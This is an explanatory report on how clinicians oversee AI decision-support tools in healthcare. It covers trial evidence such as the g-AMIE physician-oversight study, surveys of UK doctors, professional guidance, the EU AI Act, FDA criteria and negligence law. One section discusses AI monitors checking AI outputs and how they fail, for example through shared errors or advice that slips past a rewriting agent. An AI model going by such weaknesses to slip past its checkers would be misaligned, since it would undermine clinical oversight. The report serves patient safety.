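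Even when doctors form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, they may take its agreement as reassurance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then looked again with AI. They changed their ratings for various reasons, sometimes because the AI had highlighted something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

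Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they see or accept advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) concludes from earlier research that their benefits come with reduced usability. In Everett's trial, clinicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case on average, or a minute and a half excluding those who did not follow the procedure. At 30 patients a day, that adds 30 to 45 minutes. The University of Melbourne's *Who should decide?* describes a project, funded in 2026, that will test a "human-first" design on heart attack cases. The project has no results yet.

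### Letting AI take the history and a doctor approve the plan

Google researchers have proposed a larger change, in which the AI talks to the patient and a doctor reviews the case later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, g-AMIE, which interviews the patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or treatment advice. It then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads the transcript, edits the note and message, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

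This should help because the doctor can review the case when they have time, and the patient hears nothing until the doctor approves it. To test it, Vedadi and colleagues had actors play patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to g-AMIE, one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's rules, so they took a history by text without giving advice. Another 20 physicians with more experience oversaw the cases without knowing who had done the interview.

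g-AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. An AI system graded these answers, though independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher. The comparison says little about ordinary care, because doctors don't normally interview patients by text and keep quiet about what they think. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what the clinicians can do.

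The overseers approved the message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases. They approved the same share for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose diagnoses were right much less often. The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses of the early-career physicians, whose drafts were weaker, in 12 of 60.

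The earlier calculation predicted this pattern, in which the same reviewers add more errors as the drafts get better. The ratings may exaggerate it, because overseers often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, and the physicians who rated the notes may have marked them down for that. But the raters also approved of the overseers' final decisions in only half of g-AMIE's cases, mostly because of poor editing.

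Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but the physician never meets the patient. They can ask for a follow-up only if they suspect that something is missing, and a transcript may give no hint of, for example, the stairs outside the patient's home. Alternatively, the AI can take the history before the doctor sees the patient as usual, as in the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. This saves less time but keeps the doctor's best source of new information, which is meeting the patient.

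### AI that checks AI

Software can check every output without fatigue. g-AMIE already has a separate AI agent that reads each message before the patient sees it and makes up to three attempts to rewrite any that contain medical advice. Physicians still found medical advice in 10% of g-AMIE's conversations. The study had no version without the check, so nobody can tell how much advice the check prevented.

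A second model can also help when a conversation has misled the first. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes a study in which simulated patients gave biased accounts of their illness to six LLMs, whose diagnoses became much less accurate. Changing the LLMs' instructions helped little, but adding a second LLM to reason about the case restored most of the lost accuracy. The result may not hold for real patients.

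The main objection to using one model to check another is that both may make the same mistakes. LLM developers train their models on much of the same text, and a model that has learned an outdated dose may approve the same dose from another. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It misses 20 errors, so about 2% of the answers it passes are wrong. Now suppose the checker shares half of the tool's mistakes and never flags those, but still flags 80% of the rest. It misses 60 errors, and nearly 7% of the answers it passes are wrong, but the doctor would see the same approval in both cases.

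Averaging several models, as in the nudge trial, helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A hospital can measure this by collecting real errors made by its tool and counting how many the checker flags. Planted errors are not suitable for this test. Shared mistakes should matter less for narrow checks against an outside source, such as comparing every drug name and dose with the hospital's formulary (its list of approved medicines). Ordinary software can do much of this checking without an LLM.

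### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | Clinicians cannot see why the tool gave its advice | More to read | More accurate radiologists, but no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than with a short answer |
| Citations | Clinicians cannot verify a claim | Time to read the sources | Accuracy rose, but no comparison with the same tool without citations |
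| One recommendation instead of several options | Advice takes too much effort to interpret | Very little | Better than options to avoid, not clearly better than no AI |
| Confidence signal | Clinicians do not know which advice to doubt | Running extra models on each case | Higher scores in one trial of 72 physicians, with planted errors |
| Clinician answers before seeing the AI's opinion | Anchoring and loss of practice | About a minute per case | No clear difference in overall score, but worse final decisions than with AI first |
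| AI takes the history, physician approves | Too little time to review advice properly | The physician does not meet the patient | Simulated patients only, and edits rarely improved the AI's diagnoses |
| Automated second check | Too many outputs for people to check | False alarms and shared errors | Mostly simulations |

None of these remedies has good evidence from routine care. The confidence signal has the most promising result for catching wrong advice, and a hospital could add one without changing how its clinicians work. The hospital should first check that the signal flags the tool's real errors and does not make doctors less likely to follow good advice.

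Explanations, citations and confidence signals also can't help a patient whose sepsis score never triggers an alert, because they only accompany advice that the tool has given. An automated check might find some of these patients if it uses different information from the original tool. Otherwise, somebody has to look at the patient without waiting for a prompt. This need is a better argument for asking clinicians to form their own opinion first than anything in the trial scores.

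## What professional guidance tells clinicians and where it is silent

Most remedies that researchers have tested change the tool or how a hospital uses it. A doctor who opens a chatbot on their own phone gets none of these and has to rely on training and professional guidance about AI. Much of that guidance comes from the bodies that license and can discipline doctors.

### How many clinicians use AI, and how many have had training

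Charlotte Blease led an online survey of UK general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) about generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that 25% of respondents used these tools in clinical work, up from 20% in 2024.

The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* covers AI tools of any kind. The think tank added its questions to the Royal College of General Practitioners' 2025 survey of GPs. The Royal College of Physicians' *'The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI'* (2026) reports results from a survey of hospital doctors, which the college emailed to its members in June 2025. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, surveyed doctors more generally. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, published the results in *Doctors using AI share thoughts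 on its growing use in medicine*, along with interviews with some respondents.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala University | UK GPs | Use generative AI in clinical work | 25% |
| Nuffield Trust | 2,108 UK GPs | Use AI tools in clinical practice | 28% |
| Turing Institute, cited by the General Medical Council | Nearly 1,000 UK doctors | Used some form of AI in the past 12 months | 29% |
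| Royal College of Physicians | 305 UK physicians | Use personal access to AI tools for clinical questions | 69% |

Three of the figures are similar, but they measure different things. A GP whose only AI tool is software that checks photographs of skin for cancer would count as a user in the Nuffield survey but not in Blease's.

Doctors may also use AI without knowing it. In the GMC's interviews, many were unsure which of their tools counted as AI. A doctor who looks at a risk score every day could honestly say they don't use AI, so the 29% figure may be too low.

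The 69% is probably too high. The Royal College of Physicians emailed 18,808 people, and 541 of them (about 3%) answered its question about barriers to AI. Only 305 answered the question about personal tools, and about 210 of them said they used such tools. If the other 236 skipped that question because they do not use AI, the share falls to 39%. Doctors interested in AI may also have been more likely to open the email. All four surveys have this weakness to some degree, because doctors chose whether to reply.

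Most of this use is for tasks other than decision support. In the Nuffield survey, 57% of the GPs who used AI used it for notes and other clinical documentation, and 28% used it for clinical decisions, which is about 8% of all the GPs who replied. In Blease's survey, 27% used generative AI to suggest possible diagnoses and 24% for treatment or referrals. If these are shares of users, about 7% of all the GPs surveyed used it for diagnosis, which is close to the Nuffield figure for clinical decisions.

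Few of these doctors have had any training. In Blease's survey, 95% reported none, though the university's announcement does not make clear whether this means 95% of all GPs or of those who use AI. In either case, at least four in five users would be untrained. Even if the figure covers all GPs and the 5% with training all use AI, they would make up only a fifth of the 25% who use it. Among hospital physicians, 79% said they needed training in clinical AI tools and 66% had no access to it.

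Employers often play no part either. In the Nuffield survey, 13% of GPs used only tools from their practice, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both, so more than half of the GPs who used AI used at least one tool their practice had not provided. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) adds that GPs often choose tools based on what colleagues tell them or on AI companies' marketing. The college's chair, Victoria Tzortziou-Brown, describes GPs as "flying blind".

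Local rules also differ. GPs in the Nuffield focus groups reported that some integrated care boards, the bodies that plan NHS services in each part of England, forbid all use of AI, while others encourage GPs to try it.

Among GPs who already use AI, about 80% were concerned about professional liability and about 70% about clinical errors. They may be less sure of what others expect of them than of whether the tool works. But the questions did not measure how worried they were, so the gap is only weak evidence for this.

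### Five questions that guidance needs to answer

Clinicians who want to use an AI tool properly need to know, at a minimum, whether they must tell the patient, whether the patient may refuse, what data they may enter, what to do when they disagree with the tool, and how much checking is enough.

Two Australian documents address most of them. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (AHPRA), which regulates health professionals, published guidance in August 2024, and the health department has an *AI Clinical Use Guide*. The table below is based on a summary of both on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. The full documents may go further on some points. "Duty only" marks an answer that gives clinicians a goal but no method for achieving it.

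| Question | AHPRA's guidance | *AI Clinical Use Guide* | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must I tell the patient? | Yes | Yes, through a set procedure | Partial: clinicians design the procedure |
| May the patient refuse? | Implied, since patients must take part in decisions about tools that need their personal data | Implied, since clinicians need a clear process for informed consent | Duty only |
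| What data may I enter? | No list, but tools that need personal data require the patient's involvement | No list | None |
| What do I do when I disagree with the tool? | Apply human judgement | Apply professional judgement and remain responsible for the result | Duty only |
| How much checking is enough? | No amount given | Enough to confirm that results and records are accurate and complete, with regular reviews | Duty only |

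The duty to tell patients is easy to follow when a doctor opens a chatbot during a consultation, but harder when software runs on every patient. The sepsis model described earlier updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so it may have scored a patient dozens of times before a nurse's shift starts. The hospital could mention the model in its admission papers, or the nurse could mention it when an alert appears. Either might count as informing the patient, but a sick person is much more likely to notice it if the nurse tells them.

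Giving patients a right to refuse AI raises a similar problem. A doctor can leave a chatbot closed if a patient doesn't want it involved, but a nurse usually can't switch off a sepsis score for one patient and may not know whether anyone at the hospital can.

AHPRA's duty of consent covers when doctors must involve the patient, but not what patient information they may enter into an AI tool. UK doctors who used generative AI said in the GMC's interviews that they knew they could not enter confidential information, so they had made their own rule of having it write templates without personal details. This works for a standard letter but less well for a diagnosis, because the details that make a case hard, such as a rare disease or an unusual job, can also identify the patient.

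The instruction to "apply your judgement" does not cover the hardest case, where a doctor has already done so and still disagrees with the tool. In the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, some clinicians who disagreed with a tool examined the patient again, ordered a test or asked a colleague. A professional body could turn these steps into a short procedure.

### How much checking is enough

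A duty to apply human judgement to AI outputs is workable only if a person can look at each one. This is realistic for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. But the sepsis model produces 96 scores per patient per day, or 2,880 on a ward with 30 patients. Staff cannot judge them all, so they look at the alerts, and the duty does not protect patients the model misses.

The right amount of checking also depends on the tool's error rate and the harm a missed error would do, as the earlier calculation showed, so no single instruction can suit every tool.

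In its guidance, AHPRA expects practitioners to understand the tools they use, including how developers trained them, what they are for and what their limitations are. This is sensible, but clinicians often cannot do it alone. A doctor at Emory Healthcare who read about the sepsis model's results at the University of Michigan would learn little about what a score of 25 means at Emory. Only the hospital can find that out, by running the model on its own patients.

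The Guide's advice on updates has the same weakness. It asks clinicians to keep watching what a tool does, because its functions can "creep" as the developer releases new versions. Australia's medical device regulator covers AI scribes (software that turns a recorded consultation into notes) only if they go beyond transcription into analysis, diagnosis or treatment advice. An update that adds suggested diagnoses could turn an unregulated scribe into a medical device. The developer knows about the change in advance, but a busy GP may notice only a new box on the screen.

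The term "regular review" does not specify how often a doctor should review a tool's outputs, or how many. If 4% of the tool's advice is unsafe, about the same share as for the red alerts in the Kenyan trial, a doctor who reviews a random sample of n outputs has a 0.96ⁿ chance of seeing no unsafe advice.

| Outputs reviewed | Chance of finding nothing unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 50 | 13% |
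| 100 | 2% |

A doctor who reviewed 20 outputs would have followed the instruction, but nearly half the time would wrongly conclude that the tool never gave unsafe advice. This optimistically assumes that the doctor recognises every piece of unsafe advice in the sample. A hospital could review 100 outputs much more easily than one doctor could, and everyone who used the tool could rely on the result.

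So a professional body probably should not give one number for all tools, but it could tell clinicians what the number depends on and who is responsible for working it out.

### What UK doctors have to go on

UK doctors face the same five questions, and the GMC applies its existing professional standards to AI. Asked in its interviews what they do when they disagree with a tool, many doctors said they felt confident to override it and that they remained responsible for the patient. Some looked to regulators such as the GMC for more guidance as the systems become more sophisticated.

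The interviewed doctors' confidence is weak evidence that they would override the right outputs, because they already used AI and had agreed to talk about it. The clinicians in Kenya also felt free to reject the software's advice, and the expert panel thought they were often wrong to do so.

Some of the GMC's interviewees did not trust the accuracy of some diagnostic tools, so they spent more time checking the results and doubted that AI made them more efficient. They may well have been the most careful users in the study. But if checking takes more time than the tool saves, a doctor with a full clinic has a strong reason to check less or stop using the tool.

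National guidance is most developed for AI scribes. The Nuffield Trust found that for other AI tools, GPs depend heavily on what their practice or local board has decided. GPs use AI most often for notes, so the focus on scribes makes sense, but a wrong diagnosis could easily do more harm than a badly summarised conversation.

Even the guidance on scribes has been hard to follow. The Mondaq article reports that in June 2025, NHS England told the health service that any scribe that summarises needs approval from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator. But the HTN health technology news article *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes newer MHRA guidance. Under that guidance, some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review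 are not medical devices.

A doctor who remembered only the 2025 rule might wrongly think that the regulator had checked a scribe. For an unregulated scribe, the clinician's review may be the main safeguard. The MHRA advises users of such products to "carefully consider what information and practices are needed to ensure safe deployment". This advice includes no method for doing so, and in a small practice the task may fall to a GP who has had no training.

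Clinicians can report errors made by medical devices that use AI through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which is best known for collecting reports of side effects from medicines. Many clinicians don't know this, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, a summary of 761 responses to a public call for evidence.

### What the National Commission recommends

The call for evidence was part of the work of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, chaired the commission, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP, was his deputy. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

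The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the public told the Commission they were open to AI in their care if there were strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight, and openness about when and how clinicians use it. In workshops with 78 members of the public, the Health Foundation, a charity, also found that people regarded human oversight as an essential condition.

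In their foreword to the MHRA report *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), Denniston and Hughes write that the public wants AI and healthcare staff each to do the work that suits them best. This is close to the argument that clinicians should look for what the notes leave out instead of redoing the tool's reasoning. To work that way, staff need to know what a particular tool does badly.

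Two of the recommendations, summarised by Susannah Jury and Issy Peacock in an article on Mondaq, deal directly with this. Under Recommendation 30, the UK's health departments should publish guidance on what an organisation should have in place before it adopts AI, and set up a national system for learning from experience. Under Recommendation 33, healthcare providers should make sure their staff are well equipped to use AI.

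HTN adds that the guidance would include a "readiness toolbox" tailored to introducing and continuing to use specific medical products. Providers would share with one another how they control risks. The link to specific products matters because general guidance on AI cannot answer the question about checking. Guidance for the sepsis model could tell each hospital how to set its threshold, how many alerts to expect and how often to look for missed cases.

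Recommendation 28 concerns contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers that would set out who is responsible for each risk control. The Commission hopes this will stop frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. For example, if a contract required the manufacturer to announce every change of function, clinicians would no longer have to discover these changes themselves.

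The Commission proposes what the MHRA calls a proportionate approach to telling patients about AI. This could solve the problem of the sepsis score if it means a general notice for background software and a conversation when AI strongly influences an individual patient's treatment. Somebody still has to decide which uses require a conversation, or each clinician will decide differently.

All three recommendations work through the organisation that provides care, so they could easily miss GPs who found their own tools. When a doctor uses a personal ChatGPT account, there is no contract between a manufacturer and a provider, and the practice may not know about the tool, let alone have assessed it. In general practice the provider can also be a few GPs who own the business, so telling the provider to train its staff can mean telling untrained doctors to train themselves.

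A national list of approved tools might help more of these doctors. The Royal College of Physicians wants the health department to set up a central bank of algorithms, AI tools and apps that meet national standards. The college says the NHS is too slow to give clinicians safe, approved tools, which may be one reason so many of the physicians who replied use their own. Doctors could learn from a list whether they may use each product and what they may enter into it, but not how to check its advice.

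The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), an article by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the next steps. The Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England will develop the readiness toolbox with the other UK nations. Professional regulators, education bodies and healthcare organisations are expected to work together on training. A working group that includes the professional regulators will try to clarify who is responsible for what.

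The acceptance does not change the law by itself. The detailed plan is not due until spring 2027, nearly two years after four in five physicians in the college's survey said they needed training. In *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), the MHRA tells health professionals that the recommendations could bring better information about tools, clearer responsibilities and stronger training. The stronger training depends on somebody writing it and giving staff time to attend.

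The content of that training also matters. The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite their training, so a similar course will probably leave doctors open to the same mistakes. They might benefit more from practising on a mix of correct advice and real errors from the tool they will use, then seeing which errors they missed. Nobody has yet shown that this works in routine care, but a hospital could test it cheaply.

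### Are general professional duties enough?

Guidance specific to AI is arguably unnecessary. Doctors already have to be competent, protect confidentiality, obtain consent and take responsibility for their decisions. They apply these duties to new drugs, scanners and advice from colleagues, and no regulator writes a separate rulebook for each. AHPRA's principles are largely these duties applied to AI. The UK doctors who kept confidential details out of chatbots may have needed only the ordinary rule on confidentiality.

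General duties also last longer than detailed rules. The 2025 rule on scribes needed clarifying within about a year, and detailed advice on how to check GPT-4o would already be out of date. Doctors might also treat a long list of steps as a form to complete and spend less time thinking about the patient. Clinicians do not seem to want to hand over responsibility. Patient Safety Learning reports that health professionals who responded to the Commission stressed the need to maintain clinical accountability.

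The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health profession regulators, argues by contrast that AI has increased the need for up-to-date guidance from them. It says that clarifying who is responsible for what, and when, would make professionals more confident and adoption faster and safer. It held a workshop on what professional guidance could do because it saw an urgent need to address uncertainty about responsibility, oversight and implementation. The Authority might be expected to see a role for the regulators it oversees, but the surveys of doctors also show demand for guidance.

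A general duty to use professional judgement is enough for blood tests because other people have already done the work that the doctor cannot do. A doctor can rely on a potassium result without checking the chemistry behind it because a laboratory has calibrated the machine, runs regular quality checks and prints a normal range next to the number. If a result makes no sense for the patient, the doctor can repeat the test.

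Many AI tools come without that support. A GP using a chatbot has no local error rate, no normal range and often nobody to call. Asking the chatbot again is a poor substitute for a repeat test, since it may make the same mistake twice. Under a general duty, the GP therefore has to do the laboratory's job as well as their own.

Both sides are therefore right, but about different documents. A professional regulator is well placed to set the duties, which should stay general. The organisation that deploys a tool should write the method, make it specific to that tool and its setting, and keep it up to date. Doctors most need their regulator to say clearly that they may rely on an organisation that has done this work, and to tell them what to do when it hasn't.

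The Nuffield Trust suggests that GP practices consider writing their own protocols until national guidance arrives. These might cover patient consent, approved tools and how to report harm. That list leaves out how to check a tool's answers and what to do when a clinician disagrees with them, but a practice could add both on a single page. With a chatbot that suggests diagnoses, for example, the GP could write down their own diagnosis before using it, and keep anything that might identify the patient out of the prompt. They would look up every drug and dose in their usual reference. If the chatbot disagreed with them, they would go back to the patient or ask a colleague, and record what settled the question. Once a quarter, one GP would review 100 randomly chosen answers and share the errors with the others.

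No trial has tested such a protocol, and the right details would vary between practices. For the quarterly review, the practice needs a record of what the chatbot told everyone. It can't get that from conversations on its doctors' personal accounts, so it would first have to provide the chatbot.

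## What the law requires and who answers for a mistake

Professional guidance mostly tells clinicians to use their judgement. The law can do more, because regulators can make developers and hospitals provide what clinicians need to check a tool, and courts can decide who pays when the check fails.

### What the EU AI Act asks of developers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets its strictest duties for high-risk ones. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect the high-risk group to include many clinical tools, such as diagnostic software, decision support and triage algorithms. The Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, such as the hospitals that use them.

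Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

These requirements match much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for oversight. A stop button gives the overseer causal power, and information about the tool's limits gives them epistemic access. But making overseers aware of automation bias is probably weak protection, even if a developer puts a warning on every screen. The physicians in Pakistan had much more preparation than a warning, and planted errors still misled them.

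Under Article 26, hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and make sure the data they feed into it are representative. They must also assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

This wording allows people other than doctors to do the job. A hospital could ask a ward nurse to respond to sepsis alerts and an analyst to track how many cases the model misses. The nurse would need the authority to dismiss an alert, and the analyst would need the authority to get a badly chosen threshold changed.

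"Support" could reasonably include time. In the earlier example, staff spent 50 minutes checking sepsis alerts for every true alert they found. A hospital that set aside no time for this would find it hard to argue that it had supported its nurses.

Article 26 does not specify how a hospital should show that an overseer is competent. The easiest proof is a course certificate. A better test would be the practice cases suggested earlier for training, which mix correct advice with the tool's real errors.

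### How the 2026 amendments changed the timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

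Decision support that legally counts as a medical device should therefore have the later deadline. Dennstädt and colleagues also cite Annex III for clinical tools such as triage algorithms, so some tools may have to comply in 2027. Their paper, published in June 2026, still uses the old deadline. It cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

Some tools may be exempt from these duties for much longer. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A sepsis model launched in 2027 could therefore be used for years without meeting the duties that would apply from the start to a similar model launched in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule, which could affect public hospitals.

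The Act still covers medical devices after the amendments. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* reports that the deal fully exempts machinery from direct application of the Act, but gives medical devices only a more limited mechanism for handling overlaps between the Act and existing device law.

The AI literacy duty already applies, but in a weaker form than the original, which required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed removing this duty, but legislators kept a version requiring organisations to take measures to support AI literacy. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that this version requires no specific outcome. A hospital can therefore comply by running a course, even if attendees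 get no better at catching errors.

The stricter requirement for competent overseers in Article 26 remains, but it will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, an EU hospital must take steps to educate its staff about AI, but the Act does not require it to show that anyone can oversee a particular diagnostic tool.

### How the FDA relies on the clinician's check

In the United States, the clinician's ability to check software helps decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA reissued its guidance on this exclusion on 29 January 2026. Two of its officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

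1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

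Software that reads scans fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however easy it is to check. For software that works from a patient's record, the fourth criterion often matters most. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, the FDA recommends that developers state which patients and users the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also point out relevant facts and problems such as missing data.

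The FDA assumes that clinicians cannot do this review when a decision is urgent. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to enforce them for a version that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. It also treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, which would include a tool that works like the sepsis model in Boston.

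Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not defined when a decision is time-critical. It is unclear, for example, whether the term covers the next day's insulin doses, which a doctor confirms on morning rounds.

### Does being able to review advice protect patients?

The FDA bases the time limit on the idea that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. This is plausible, but the physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice even with more than 12 minutes per case.

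Showing clinicians the basis for the advice does not reliably help either. Radiologists in Spitzer's study followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses just as often when they could read its flawed reasoning as when they could not, and physicians using CORA often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, and a developer can meet it without showing that any clinician has caught an error. The FDA asks for usability testing only in "some cases". Software that meets all four criteria is outside the FDA's device rules, so the clinician's check may be the only independent one.

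The third criterion has a similar problem. The FDA treats a ranked list of options as support for the clinician's judgement, but a single specific answer as a directive. It makes an exception where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In Spitzer's experiment, however, a wrong diagnosis misled radiologists much more often when it topped a list than when it appeared alone. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that a list does not guarantee independent judgement.

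A better test would check whether clinicians who see the basis for the tool's advice reject more of its wrong outputs without rejecting many more of its right ones. The CORA study collected much of the necessary data from 46 physicians, so such a test would not need a huge trial.

The FDA is considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper that sets no new rules. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to match scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and autonomy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that two products that draft chest X-ray reports have received a designation meant to speed up development and review, but they have not received approval.

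If radiologists approve nearly all of those drafts after a quick glance, the software is in practice writing the reports, even though the radiologist's review may make the products appear to have little autonomy. The FDA could check whether this is happening by asking developers how often reviewers catch real errors.

### One decision, four negligence cases

If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the clinician was negligent. Broadly, the patient must show that the care fell below an acceptable standard and caused the harm. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, UK courts consider whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what the doctor did.

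*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) includes a mock consultation in which a pregnant woman has a vertical scar from an earlier birth at 26 weeks. One of the doctors in the study called the scar a well-established reason to avoid a vaginal birth. Suppose an AI tool recommends either a vaginal birth or a caesarean, and the doctor decides whether to follow it.

| The doctor | What happens | How the Bolam test might apply |
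|---|---|---|
| Accepts wrong advice | The tool recommends a vaginal birth, the doctor agrees, and the scar tears | Other doctors would probably not support the decision, because the scar was in the record |
| Rejects right advice | The tool recommends a caesarean, the doctor advises a vaginal birth, and the scar tears | The same, and the doctor must also explain why they ignored a correct recommendation |
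| Accepts right advice | The woman has a caesarean and a complication from the surgery | Other doctors would support the decision, and the tool agreed with it |
| Rejects wrong advice | The tool recommends a vaginal birth, the doctor performs a caesarean, and the surgery causes a complication | Other doctors would support the decision, but the doctor must explain the override |

This table applies the test to an invented case, and a real judgment would depend on the evidence. The doctor who discussed the scar expected the first outcome. She thought an expert panel would conclude that the AI's output had put her off, and that it would be her fault.

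In the first case, the claim against the doctor would be weaker if the error were harder to see. If someone had left the scar out of the record, or the tool had miscalculated a risk in a way that no doctor could notice, responsible doctors might have made the same decision. The patient might then have to pursue the hospital or the developer.

In the fourth case, oversight worked as intended, but the doctor still has to explain rejecting the recommendation. Lawton and colleagues expect this to be an obvious line of questioning in court. The logs that the AI Act requires could make overrides easier to find, but they could also help doctors show what information they had at the time.

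None of the four cases covers a sepsis alert that never appears. A court could ask whether a responsible doctor would have recognised the sepsis without it, but it might also need to ask why the hospital chose the alert's threshold.

### Why a doctor might follow advice they doubt

Lawton and colleagues cite research by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) in which jurors considered it more reasonable for a doctor to accept AI advice, even when non-standard, than to reject it. English negligence claims almost never go before a jury, so this finding matters more in the United States. If real juries react the same way, doctors have a reason to follow advice they believe is wrong.

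Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that the AI's advice is wrong, and that the patient will come to harm if the doctor makes the wrong choice. Accepting the advice carries a 70% risk of harm and rejecting it a 30% risk, so rejecting it is much safer for the patient. Now suppose that a harmed patient wins a claim 20% of the time if the doctor followed the AI and 50% of the time if the doctor overrode it. The doctor's chance of losing a claim is then 14% if they accept the advice (0.7 × 0.2) and 15% if they reject it (0.3 × 0.5), so a doctor who cared only about liability would accept it.

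In general, if the doctor thinks the advice is wrong with probability p, accepting it is legally safer when

(success rate of claims after an override) / (success rate after following the AI) > p / (1 − p).

At 70% certainty, claims after an override would have to succeed at least 2.3 times as often, and at 90% certainty, nine times as often. Fear of being sued is therefore most likely to change close decisions, where the doctor has doubts but could defend either choice. To judge how serious this problem is, we would need to know the ratio of the two success rates, not just that jurors prefer doctors who agree with the AI.

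Lawton and colleagues call this behaviour algorithmic deference. It differs from automation bias, in which a doctor trusts the tool too much, because a deferring doctor may follow the tool despite distrusting it. Better explanations might reduce automation bias, but they may not help a doctor who already suspects that the advice is wrong.

### Do clinicians take the blame for systems they cannot inspect?

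Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", because a clinician who gives final approval could draw liability away from the people who designed, bought and configured the AI.

Their evidence comes from Shared CAIRE, a project that recruited 21 UK clinicians who worked in diabetes or obstetrics. Each held three mock consultations. Some consultations used no AI, and the rest used a prototype whose outputs the researchers had written in advance. The prototype came in five versions, from one that only displayed information to one that had already agreed a plan with the patient. In each specialty, the researchers wrote one scenario in which the AI's recommendation conflicted with clinical guidance and another in which it oversimplified the case.

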